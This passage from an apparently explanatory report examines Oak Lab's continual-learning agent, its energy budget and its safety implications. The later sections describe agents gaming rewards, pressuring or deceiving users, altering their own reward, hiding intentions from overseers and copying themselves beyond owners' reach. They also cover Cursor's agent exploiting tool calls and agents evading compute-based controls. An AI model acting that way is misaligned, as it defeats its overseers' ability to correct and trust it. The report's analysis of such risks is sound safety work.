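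The varied examples suggest a different remedy. In another test, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more. When they taught the later facts by repetition, the model answered 8 or 9 percent of the questions about the first fact, compared with 44 to 48 percent when they used varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. Much of the forgetting therefore came from narrow training on the later facts. This could be a problem for Oak Lab, because a single stream of experience is narrow for long stretches, as when a robot spends ten minutes in one corridor. A robot might broaden its experience by imagining variations with a world model, but that would be closer to planning or replay than to the cure Sutton described.

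O'Neill and colleagues also found signs that forgotten facts weren't entirely lost. They looked at 54 cases in which a model trained by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the model retained 69 percent of the increase in probability that training had given to a sentence stating the fact. Some forgetting may be a failure to use knowledge that is still in the weights. A method that only keeps old weights from moving might not fix this. When the team pushed successive updates to use separate directions in the network, accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7 percent, hardly better than the 44.4 percent without that constraint.

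Other methods avoid changing the main weights. Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, leave a model frozen and train small adjustments to its internal signals. Similar tasks share an adjustment, and each task also gets a small one of its own that later tasks can't overwrite. They report less forgetting than strong LoRA-based methods. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained language models, so developers don't have to train a new one from scratch. These models learned new facts with minimal forgetting, while full finetuning badly damaged their reasoning.

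None of this solves the problem either. The sparse memory model lost 11 percent of its score after learning 1,000 facts. If every further thousand caused the same proportional loss, it would have 31 percent of its original score left after 10,000. Learning a thousand trivia facts also doesn't test whether a model can keep forming new concepts, which was Sutton's standard. His own approach might do better by that standard, since generate and test is supposed to create features, while most of these other methods only protect or adjust existing ones.

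### What language models learn after release

As of December 2026, the weights of most language models in ordinary use never change, though Cursor is an exception. Most assistants learn about their users by writing notes, which a program stores and later puts back into the context when they are relevant. This works well for single facts. The original Qwen model answered 4 percent of O'Neill and colleagues' questions correctly without the fact and 91 percent with the fact in its prompt. They graded those answers more leniently than the ones in the table, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. Adding a note also leaves the model's other knowledge unchanged, and a user can correct or delete the note.

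Test-time training changes a model's weights while it is in use, usually for a short time. In December 2025 Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues presented a three-billion-parameter model that trains on a long text as it reads, compressing the text into some of its weights. It predicted text about as well as a standard model that keeps the whole text available, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster. It was much worse at retrieving a specific detail from a long text. Its developers had prepared it during training for the learning it would do later, which supports Javed's view that a network has to learn how to learn. But this learning is for the current text and doesn't accumulate over a lifetime.

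In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT presented SEAL, a model that writes its own training material. It reads a passage, writes out the implications and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing implications that improve its later answers. Its accuracy on questions about a passage it could no longer see rose to 47 percent, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. That fits O'Neill and colleagues' result with varied examples. It also weakens Javed's argument that people have to decide what good synthetic data is, since SEAL generates the data and its later score determines which data is selected. But people still chose the passages and questions, and the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

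CLaaS is closer to what the founders want, because it trains a model on the results of its actions in use. To limit forgetting, it also retrains the model on stored experience, which Oak Lab means to do without. These systems show that language models can keep learning after release in several useful ways, but they haven't shown that one model can build new skills for years from a single stream, without stored data and without losing old skills.

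### A fifth or a quarter of intelligence

Sutton praised language models in the interview as an "amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language by neural networks, but he is frustrated that people present them as all of AI. Fluent use of language, he said, is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". In its summary of the episode, Sequoia Capital wrote that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. That is a different claim, because these models also write programs and prove theorems.

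The figure is Sutton's opinion, and he didn't say what he was counting. He may have meant that language is one part of the mind among several, which studies of brain damage support. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who had largely lost their grasp of grammar but could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets. In people, some kinds of reasoning can survive severe damage to language. But a language model acquires both language and reasoning from text, so these studies don't show how much of intelligence such a model has.

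He may instead have been estimating how much of the research is finished. If so, the remaining three quarters would include perception, world models, planning and the discovery of abstractions, which take up most of the Alberta Plan. The plan has no step for language. Or he could have meant the share of useful work that fluent language makes possible. A quarter seems low for office work, though high for construction.

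Another problem with any such percentage is that the parts of intelligence may not simply add up. In Sutton's OaK design, planning depends on a model, the model depends on abstractions, and all three depend on continual learning.

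## Could a trillion-parameter agent learn on 20 watts?

Oak Lab wants its trillion-parameter agent to do all of this on 20 watts, or 20 joules of energy per second. The company's website calls this its "holy grail", according to BetaKit, so it is a distant hope and not a plan for the first product. Oak Lab also claims that its methods need orders of magnitude less computing and energy than today's approach, The Next Web reported, but the launch reports include no measurements of either.

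### What the brain does with 20 watts

An adult brain burns about 415 kilocalories a day, or 23 percent of the body's total, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. That is 1.74 million joules a day, which is where the 20-watt figure comes from. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a lower estimate of about 15 watts. Intense concentration adds little, raising consumption by less than 10 percent in the regions involved, while sleep lowers the brain's total by 10 to 30 percent, according to *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020).

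Only about 3 of the brain's 20 watts go to computing and communication, according to *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. Much of the rest presumably keeps cells alive, which a chip doesn't have to do.

The brain is also much larger than the agent Oak Lab has in mind. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) estimates in *More than MACs* that the brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that a neuron fires 0.7 times a second on average. The brain therefore uses synapses at least 70 trillion times a second, while an agent that used each of its trillion weights five times a second would use weights 5 trillion times. Measured this way, Oak Lab could reach its target with a machine less than a tenth as efficient as the brain, so the target isn't physically absurd. But a synapse stores its strength where it does its work, while most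 computers keep the weights in separate memory chips and use energy to fetch them.

### Javed's doubt and Sutton's arithmetic

When Alfred Lin called the target ambitious in the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed said it was also impossible with current technology. He thought just storing a trillion parameters would probably take more than 20 watts. He expected the target to become possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms.

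Sutton supported this with a quick calculation. If computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they improve 100-fold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20. This is correct, since ten years allow 6.7 doublings. Five years allow only 3.3, a 10-fold improvement, so the agent would still need 200 watts.

Sutton called this Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip. Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. The best AI chips have become about 40 percent more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Another Epoch AI analysis found that the efficiency of graphics chips for machine learning doubled only every three years.

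Memory has improved more slowly still. Large AI chips keep model weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. According to *LLMET* (2026), moving one bit took 6.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in the HBM2E generation of 2019 and 5.74 in the HBM3E generation of 2023, a saving of 13 percent in four years.

Samsung's *Decarbonizing Our Value Chain* claims that HBM4, the 2026 generation, is 40 percent more power-efficient than HBM3E. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) modelled the effect of HBM4's lower voltages and found energy savings of only 4 to 10 percent per bit at the same speed. With both generations at top speed, the saving disappeared at one of the voltage settings. Samsung also credits new manufacturing methods, which may explain part of the difference.

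The table applies each rate to an agent that needs 2,000 watts today.

| Rate of improvement | Gain in 5 years | Gain in 10 years | Power after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton's assumption: doubling every 18 months | 10-fold | 102-fold | 20 W |
| Leading AI chips: 40% a year | 5.4-fold | 29-fold | 69 W |
| Machine-learning graphics chips: doubling every 3 years | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 198 W |
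| Memory, if every 3-year generation matched Samsung's claim | 1.8-fold | 3.1-fold | 650 W |
| Memory, at the 2019 to 2023 rate | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1,410 W |

The agent would not reach 20 watts in ten years at any of the measured rates. It would take almost 14 years at 40 percent a year, and about 41 years at the rate Samsung's claim implies.

Chips may also be approaching a physical limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that the standard type of chip could become roughly 200 times more efficient than the processors of that time. If efficiency has risen by 40 percent a year since then, about a 70-fold improvement remains possible, less than the 100-fold that Sutton's calculation needs. But the estimate is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, so it doesn't rule out a 100-fold improvement.

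### Holding a terabyte

A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte. DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chips have to refresh it about every 64 milliseconds. In *Integrating DRAM Power-Down Modes in gem5 and Quantifying their Impact*, Jagtap, Jung and colleagues (2017) calculated that four terabytes of DRAM draw about 290 watts on standby and about 200 watts in a mode where the chips only preserve their contents. One terabyte would therefore draw 50 to 72 watts, which supports Javed.

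Those figures are for server memory from 2017, and phone memory can use less power. A phone with 12 gigabytes of memory and a 15-watt-hour battery that lasts four days on standby would draw an average of 0.16 watts for the whole device, so a terabyte of its memory would need at most 13 watts at rest. Flash memory, the kind in memory cards, needs no power to keep its contents. Storage alone doesn't make the target impossible, but an agent also needs power to use its weights.

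### Reading and changing the weights

Reading a terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, takes 8 joules for every picojoule per bit. LLMET lists 5.74 picojoules per bit for HBM3E, so one reading takes 46 joules. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 picojoules for the same type of memory, which makes 28 joules. HBM4 would take 50 to 54 joules, based on the 6.24 to 6.73 picojoules per bit in the study of its voltages.

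*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives approximate figures for memory running at full speed, which provide a check on these numbers. They imply that one reading takes 24 joules with HBM4 and 59 joules with LPDDR5, a low-power memory for mobile devices. An older rule of thumb, repeated in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), gives 160 to 330 joules, but it describes chips of a much earlier generation.

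If reading the weights once takes about 50 joules, each reading would use the agent's entire 20-watt budget for two and a half seconds. A robot that makes five decisions a second, and reads its weights for each one, would need 250 watts for the reading alone.

Learning adds much more. Backprop has to read the weights again and write the new ones. IDBD keeps two extra numbers for each weight, and eligibility traces add a third. The agent reads and writes all three on every step. The budget below assumes one byte for each number and the same energy for writing as for reading.

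| What the agent does on each step | Data moved | Energy | Power at 5 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every weight once to choose an action | 1 TB | 50 J | 250 W |
| Also changes every weight by gradient descent | 3 TB | 150 J | 750 W |
| Also learns a step size for every weight | 7 TB | 350 J | 1,750 W |
| Also keeps a trace for every weight | 9 TB | 450 J | 2,250 W |

The total is close to Sutton's 2,000 watts, although he arrived at that number by working backwards from 20. With Ma and Patterson's lowest and highest energy figures, the total ranges from 1,100 to 2,650 watts. Javed said in the interview that the right algorithm could already use less than 2,000 watts.

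The budget leaves out several things that would increase power use. One is planning, since every step the agent imagines requires reading at least part of its network again. Another is higher precision. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the tiny corrections that Oak Lab wants for most weights would often round to zero. Using two bytes per number would double the total to 4,500 watts. Rounding up or down at random, with the right probabilities, would preserve small corrections on average without the extra memory, but it would add noise.

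Arithmetic would use much less power than moving data. Computing an answer takes about two operations per weight, and backprop takes about four more, so this agent would need 30 trillion operations a second. At the best efficiency Epoch AI lists for Nvidia's H100 chip, 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt, that would take 21 watts. Ten years of improvement at 40 percent a year would reduce it to less than one watt. Reaching the 20-watt target therefore depends mainly on moving less data.

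### Using a small part of the network at a time

If the agent used and changed only 1 percent of its weights on each step, moving the data would take 22.5 watts instead of 2,250. Many language models already use a similar design, called mixture of experts, which divides the network into many separate blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, or 5.5 percent. At that share, moving the agent's data would take 124 watts.

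IDBD suits such a network well. When an input is zero, IDBD leaves its weight, step size and record of earlier changes unchanged, so the agent doesn't have to fetch them. Eligibility traces are less convenient because they fade gradually. With λ = 0.8 and no discounting, a trace still has about 1 percent of its strength after 20 steps. If a different 1 percent of the weights were active on each step, the agent would have to update about 20 percent of them each time, and the power would rise to roughly 450 watts. The power would stay much lower if most of the active weights stayed the same from one step to the next, as they might for a robot in a long corridor.

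The active weights also have to be next to each other in memory. LPDDR5 delivers at least 64 bytes at a time, according to Ma and Patterson. If the active 1 percent were scattered at random, a given 64-byte block would have a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of containing at least one active weight. The agent would have to read nearly half its memory to use 1 percent of it. Mixture of experts avoids this because each expert is one large block. An agent that keeps adding and removing individual features, as OaK is supposed to, would need a way to store related features together.

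UMass Amherst announced another approach in 2026, a network called ANT that updates only the neurons it needs at each step. The university says this can reduce energy use by orders of magnitude. However, holding the weights in memory takes the same power even when the agent uses fewer of them. With the three extra numbers per weight, the agent needs four terabytes of memory. The phone memory from the example would draw up to 52 watts at rest to hold that much.

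### Low-power hardware today

Engineers can also shorten the distance that data travel. *Neuromorphic engineering* recommends interleaving memory and computing elements, as the brain does. According to Ma and Patterson, a design with small processors on the memory chips themselves moves 5 to 10 times as much data per watt as standard memory, and one with processors on separate chips close by moves 2 to 5 times as much. A tenfold gain would cut the agent's 2,250 watts to 225. If the agent also used only a tenth of its weights on each step, the total would fall to 22.5 watts.

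Companies including Samsung and SK Hynix have built memory chips with processors on them, but software has to divide the network into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate. A one-terabyte network would have to be split into at least 15,000 pieces. Ma and Patterson think dividing networks this way is too difficult for language models in data centres but may be practical for mobile devices, which run smaller models for one user. Oak Lab's agent would also have only one user, but its network would be as large as those in data centres.

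Changing only the memory could also help. The RPU project proposes smaller HBM stacks that would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, 2.4 times less than the project's figure for HBM3E. One reading would then take about 12 joules, but the storage would be more expensive.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely, with artificial neurons that send signals only when they have something to pass on. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest such machines, has up to 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. A trillion synapses would take eight of these machines and about 20,000 watts. Intel says the machine can run its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. Even if slowing it to the brain's speed cut the power 20-fold, the agent would still need about 1,000 watts.

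These chips can also learn. A team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory ran backpropagation entirely on a neuromorphic chip, which learned to classify handwritten digits and items of clothing from two standard sets of small pictures. That is a far smaller task than training a trillion weights on input from a camera.

Ma and Patterson propose stacks of flash that would hold about ten times as much as HBM, but the stacks may be of little use to Oak Lab. They recommend them for data that seldom change, such as frozen weights, because flash wears out when a computer writes to it. If a cell survived 10,000 rewrites, an agent that rewrote it five times a second would destroy it in 33 minutes. The agent could keep its most settled weights in flash and the rest in DRAM, but it would need a reliable way to tell which weights had settled.

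### A fair comparison with data centres

An agent running all day on 20 watts uses 480 watt-hours. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. That August, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, not counting training. At those rates, the agent's daily energy would be enough for 1,400 to 2,000 prompts. A person who asks a chatbot ten questions a day therefore uses far less energy than Oak Lab's agent would.

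The comparison is very different for a robot. If it sent a request to a data centre five times a second, it would send 432,000 a day. At 0.24 watt-hours each, those requests would use 104 kilowatt-hours, more than 200 times as much as the 20-watt agent would use in a day. A request to steer a robot might be much shorter than a typical prompt, so the real difference could be smaller.

Data centres can answer prompts so cheaply because they process many at once. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as roughly

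E(b) = (mb + k) / b

where b is the number of requests in a batch, k is the energy for loading the weights and m is the extra energy for each request. If loading takes 50 joules, one user alone has to pay for all of it, while 100 users pay half a joule each. This sharing is why an efficient language model can use less energy per word than a person, whose brain spends about 6 joules on each word of conversation.

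Agents with their own weights can't share the loading in this way. The personal copy that Javed wants therefore loses one of the main advantages of a data centre, and has to make up for it by using fewer weights or moving them less far.

A server's total power is misleading for the same reason. Nvidia's DGX B200, a server with eight AI chips, can draw about 14,300 watts, as much as 715 of Oak Lab's planned 20-watt agents would. But if it served 715 people at once, each person's share would also be 20 watts.

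Training also looks less wasteful when many people share the result. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours of computing on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. Divided among 100 million users, it is 0.22 kilowatt-hours each, less than the agent would use in half a day. Newer models may need much more, but even a training run a hundred times larger would use only 2.2 kilowatt-hours per person if a billion people shared it.

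Oak Lab's agent has to learn its skills too. Running for 20 years on 20 watts would take about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, a tiny fraction of what Meta's training run used. If the agent could learn as much as a human adult in that time, it would save an enormous amount of energy, and its owners could copy it, as Sutton suggests. But nobody has shown that a network can learn this much from a single stream of experience, and a company would not want to wait 20 years. Speeding up the learning would require a simulator or a way to combine what many agents learn.

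### Are the large laboratories stuck?

Sonya Huang asked why nobody was already building more efficient systems if it was possible. Sutton joked that companies use lots of energy to show "they're real men". Javed answered that he saw no research groups that believed it was possible, so they didn't work on the technical problems. This was part of his argument that the field is stuck in a local minimum. He expects the new algorithms to perform poorly at first, then match today's performance using far less energy.

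However, the price per token of conventional AI with the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The size of the fall varied by task.

Prices depend on competition as well as energy, but the computing needed to train a model to a given level has also fallen. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an estimate that it halves about every eight months. Combined with chips that improve by 40 percent a year, that would cut the energy for training 100-fold in a little over three years. Oak Lab's competitors may therefore become much more efficient before its ten years are over.

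This progress weakens Javed's suggestion that the large laboratories neglect efficiency, but he could still be right about the local minimum, because a network can improve quickly while heading towards one. The figures are also for models that stop learning at release, and much of the saving comes from smaller models that do the work of larger ones. They don't show that anyone could update a trillion weights five times a second on little power, but they raise the question of whether an agent needs that many. Under the budget above, an agent with 10 billion weights would need only 22.5 watts, even if it changed every weight on every step.

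Total energy use could rise even if Oak Lab succeeds. A billion agents running all day on 20 watts each would use 175 terawatt-hours a year, and eight billion, about one for every person, would use 1,400. By the International Energy Agency's figures, the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 1,000 in 2030. Some agents would replace computing in data centres, but people would also use cheap agents for tasks that are now too expensive. Similarly, demand for AI computing has grown faster than the efficiency of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

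## What agents that keep learning would mean for safety

If a billion agents each learned from their own users, they would soon differ from one another. Current safety practice assumes that all copies stay the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. The developer tests the frozen model for dangerous abilities and documents the results. Those results apply to the product because every user gets the weights that the developer tested.

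Freezing a model also protects its safety training. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and a frozen model learns nothing afterwards that could overwrite this. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage, which disappears if the model keeps learning.

An agent with frozen weights can still change its behaviour if it keeps a memory of past sessions. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), researchers let agents store and reuse their experiences, and measured every 20 steps how often attacks on the agents succeeded. The rate rose sharply at first, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. Such changes would be harder to undo if the agent learned by updating its weights, because a user couldn't find one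 lesson among a trillion weights and delete it as they could a written note.

### How a tested agent can drift

Suppose the robot that looks for its charger had a few simulated collisions before release, and now subtracts 20 from the value of any route that passes close to a person. In its new owner's crowded office, it often has to squeeze past people, and nothing goes wrong. With a step size of 0.1, each uneventful pass removes a tenth of the remaining penalty, so after 20 passes the penalty is about 2.4. Accidents are rare, so a learner that adjusts to recent experience tends to forget them. Tiny learned step sizes would probably only delay the forgetting.

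In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues warn of such accidental unlearning and of malicious users deliberately feeding an agent bad data. Lawfare adds that a model could gain an ability it lacked when tested, such as carrying out a cyberattack. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) provides some evidence of accidental damage in language-model agents. Models that trained on their own output became less safe even when that output contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers' remedy was a short round of safety training afterwards, which an agent that never stops learning would need repeatedly.

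More tests before release can't fully solve this. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows that tests of a model's visible responses can't guarantee good behaviour after an update. A tiny network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b illustrates why. One copy has a = 1 and b = 4, and another has a = 2 and b = 2. Both always output four times the input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Both then train once on an input of 1 with a correct output of 5, using a step size of 0.1. The first copy's weights become 1.4 and 4.1, so it now multiplies its input by 5.74. The second copy's weights both become 2.2, so it multiplies its input by 4.84.

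Agents could also pass problems to each other. Sutton told Patel that "corruption" would become a big issue if copies of an agent shared what they had learned. He said knowledge imported from another mind could contain viruses or hidden goals, and a mind could lose itself this way. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok often calling itself MechaHitler on X, a trait that spread while the model was in use. Tests run before release would miss a trait that first appears afterward.

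### What could replace a single test

Testing every copy of a learning agent as carefully as a frozen model would take enormous effort. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. They need to do this only once for a frozen model, but testing a million learning agents daily would take three billion attempts a day. Even then, an agent that learns five times a second would change 432,000 times between tests.

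Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), therefore propose evaluating the path a system takes as it learns. Testers would let copies of the system learn in closed environments and use monitors to forecast how their behaviour will change. Before the robot went on sale, they could find out how many uneventful passes it takes for it to become less cautious. But if the world is too big for an agent to learn in advance, it is also too big for testers to cover, so they couldn't test the robot in every owner's circumstances.

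An essay on Patel's website, *era of continual learning*, suggests monthly or quarterly risk inspections of AI companies. An agent that learns five times a second would change about 39 million times in a quarter, so inspectors would have to focus more on how well a company monitors its agents than on the state of any one agent.

Several engineering practices would help. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends running a standard set of tests, built from past failures, before every update and trying each update on a few users first. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends saving versions of memory and weights so that a developer can restore an earlier one. These practices suit Cursor's shared models. But if each owner's agent had its own trillion weights, every saved version would take up at least a terabyte, and restoring one would erase whatever the agent had learned since.

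In *Position*, Amii researchers Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) reject the idea that fixed policies are safer. A robot's joints wear out and its surroundings change, so a policy that was safe at release may become unsafe. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy for when the learner misbehaves. Their main example besides Cursor is the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that kept learning which driver to send to which passenger. Lyft first compared the old and new policies by alternating between them in live use. The new system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. The three researchers thank Javed for feedback on a draft.

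Freezing a policy does have its own risks, but a company can retrain it and test it again before release. The Lyft and Cursor examples also provide little evidence about personal agents, because each company could concentrate its staff and tests on a few shared systems.

Some official rules already provide for planned changes to AI systems. Under guidance the US Food and Drug Administration finalized in December 2024, the maker of an AI medical device can get a plan for later changes authorized in advance. The plan describes what may change, how the maker will test it, and whether the changes will differ between hospitals or patients. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning don't need a new assessment for changes they specified in their initial assessment.

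This works for a scanner that adjusts to one hospital's images. It works poorly for an OaK agent, which is meant to learn things nobody could foresee. A plan could instead specify what must never change, such as the robot's top speed near people, and a separate controller that doesn't learn could enforce those limits. Such a rule against manipulating the owner is much harder to write.

### A reward that adapts to the user

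Tests can reveal bad behaviour, but the reward shapes what an agent tries to do in the first place. The charger robot has a simple reward, whereas a personal assistant has to serve many changing wishes. In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton proposed building its reward from things that can be measured in the world, with a neural network choosing and combining them to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. A very simple version would be

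reward = 0.5 × (thousands of steps) + (hours of sleep)

A day with 8,000 steps and seven hours of sleep then earns a reward of 4 + 7 = 11. If the user complains of exhaustion, the network might reduce the weight on steps from 0.5 to 0.1. The agent maximizes the measured signals, while a slower process adjusts their combination to maximize the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hoped that a little human feedback could direct a lot of independent learning and would correct a badly chosen reward.

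Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that such a system could respond to people's distress before doing serious harm. He didn't claim to have the answers and expected the problem to need an enormous amount of research.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on making reinforcement learning agents safe, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from such agents. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan would produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die.

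Byrnes starts from the fact that an agent pursues what its reward counts, which may not be what the designer meant. The fitness agent could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker. A day with 100,000 recorded steps would earn a reward of 57 instead of 11. Reducing the weight on steps to 0.1 doesn't remove the incentive, because cheating still earns 17 and honest exercise only 7.8. If the reward also counts the user's satisfaction, the agent has a reason to pressure or deceive the user into expressing it. Byrnes concludes that a clever way of choosing among rewards doesn't help if every available reward has a dangerous loophole.

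He doesn't prove that every combination has a loophole, but this part of his argument has good support. Cursor's programming agent exploited one by deliberately making broken tool calls.

Byrnes also points out that an agent plans with its learned values, which can differ from its reward. Many people avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would feel good, and some addicts take medicine that blocks the pleasure. An agent might similarly alter its own reward to protect its current aims. Temporal-difference learning corrects a wrong value only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself to a computer its owners can't reach.

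Developers currently deal with such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent plans well enough to anticipate it and hide its intentions. No OaK agent is close to that level. But if Byrnes is right, years of success with this method would be poor evidence that it will keep working.

Finally, Byrnes argues that an agent won't care about people by default. Most people have innate social drives, and language models pick up much of their behaviour from human text. An agent that learns from its own experience has neither. It can learn that people dislike being hurt and still not care whether they are. This is awkward for Sutton, because the human data he wants to do without may be one reason today's models behave fairly well. Byrnes goes too far in saying he can be "all-but-certain" that an apparently kind agent of this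 type is pretending, since nobody has built one capable enough to check. Still, if an agent is kind only because it gets more reward that way, it has no reason to stay kind when that changes.

Sutton replied on X by 25 April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. One reader of the post suggested that companies may have to solve reward cheating anyway to build extremely capable agents. Byrnes expected ordinary debugging to fix the cases seen so far, but worried about later systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning. In *Foom & Doom 2*, published that June, he added that open-ended learning would bring further severe problems. Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital in 2026 how their agent would learn, but not what its reward would be.

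### Sutton on succession and control

Sutton's approach to safety focuses mainly on the society around the agents. In a June 2025 lecture in Singapore, he said people should change the world AIs live in rather than the AIs themselves, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He expects agents to cooperate if they develop in a world where cooperation is the rational choice.

Byrnes objects that cooperation isn't always the most profitable choice for the stronger side. Europeans could have gained from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. People look after pets and retired parents because they care about them, so Byrnes wants AI systems to care about people too.

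Sutton also thinks that succession, in which AI or technologically augmented humans take over from people as they are now, is inevitable. He gave Patel four reasons:

1. No government or organization can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

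Sutton regards the shift from living things that copy themselves to things designed by intelligent beings as one of the universe's great transitions. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them.

Patel accepted all four steps but said that kinship did not guarantee a good outcome, since the Nazis were human too. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who holds power, and that he is open to change because he thinks the state of the world is "pretty bad". When Patel proposed giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked if there were any values that everyone could agree on. He did agree that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his forecast that succession is inevitable, since people who don't want it would be unable to refuse it.

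Sutton is also wary of attempts to control AI. In May 2025 he described calls for a pause, safety requirements and limits on computing power as centralized control driven by fear (Hemmadi, *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, 2025). That September he told reporters in Heidelberg that it was "far too early" to regulate AI. He said he would like to live in a world like a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none dominates (BTA, *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton*, 2025). The same month, he said in Shanghai that organizations and people who benefit from the fear of AI were stoking it (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025).

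Concentrated power is a danger, and a safety rule can protect large companies from competitors. But Sutton's fourth step, that power flows to the most intelligent, conflicts with the reef he describes, because something would have to stop the most capable AI from dominating the rest. Many agents of similar ability might keep each other in check, though he hasn't shown that their abilities would stay similar. Byrnes also accuses him of treating the only options as building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever through a global dictatorship. Byrnes doesn't think Sutton wants people to die out, and Sutton denies arguing for it.

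In the Sequoia Capital interview, Alfred Lin asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded. Sutton said, "I don't think that's true at all." He expects the world to become more exciting for people and to contain many artificial minds of a single design. That future is compatible with succession if people can lead interesting lives without being in charge, but he didn't explain what would protect them.

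### Oak Lab and limits based on computing power

Oak Lab doesn't appear to have published a safety policy. BetaKit's description of the company's website covers its algorithms and energy goal but not a safety policy, and the founders didn't mention one to Sequoia. California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Oak Lab, a new company of five to fifteen people, is unlikely to meet either condition.

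An agent like the one Oak Lab wants to build might never reach such a threshold. Even at 30 trillion operations a second, enough to update all its weights five times a second, it would need about 106,000 years to reach California's threshold. It would need about 10,600 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. After 20 years, when its designers might hope for it to have the abilities of an adult human, it would have used about a five-hundredth of the EU figure.

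A million copies would reach the EU threshold in less than four days, but it is unclear whether regulators would count their separate learning as the training of one model. A company that trained the first agent quickly in a large simulation might cross it before selling any copies. The EU can also designate a model on other grounds, including how many parameters and users it has.

Agents that need little power would weaken other controls too. Goemans and colleagues discuss having cloud companies watch for unusual bursts of computing, but an agent that ran on its owner's 20-watt device wouldn't use the cloud. Export controls on large AI chips would also matter less. This problem is still distant, because such an agent would need much more power today.

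Regulators could instead supervise the companies that make the agents, however little computing the agents use. Goemans and colleagues call this entity governance and acknowledge that it works poorly when AI development is decentralized, as Sutton would like it to be.
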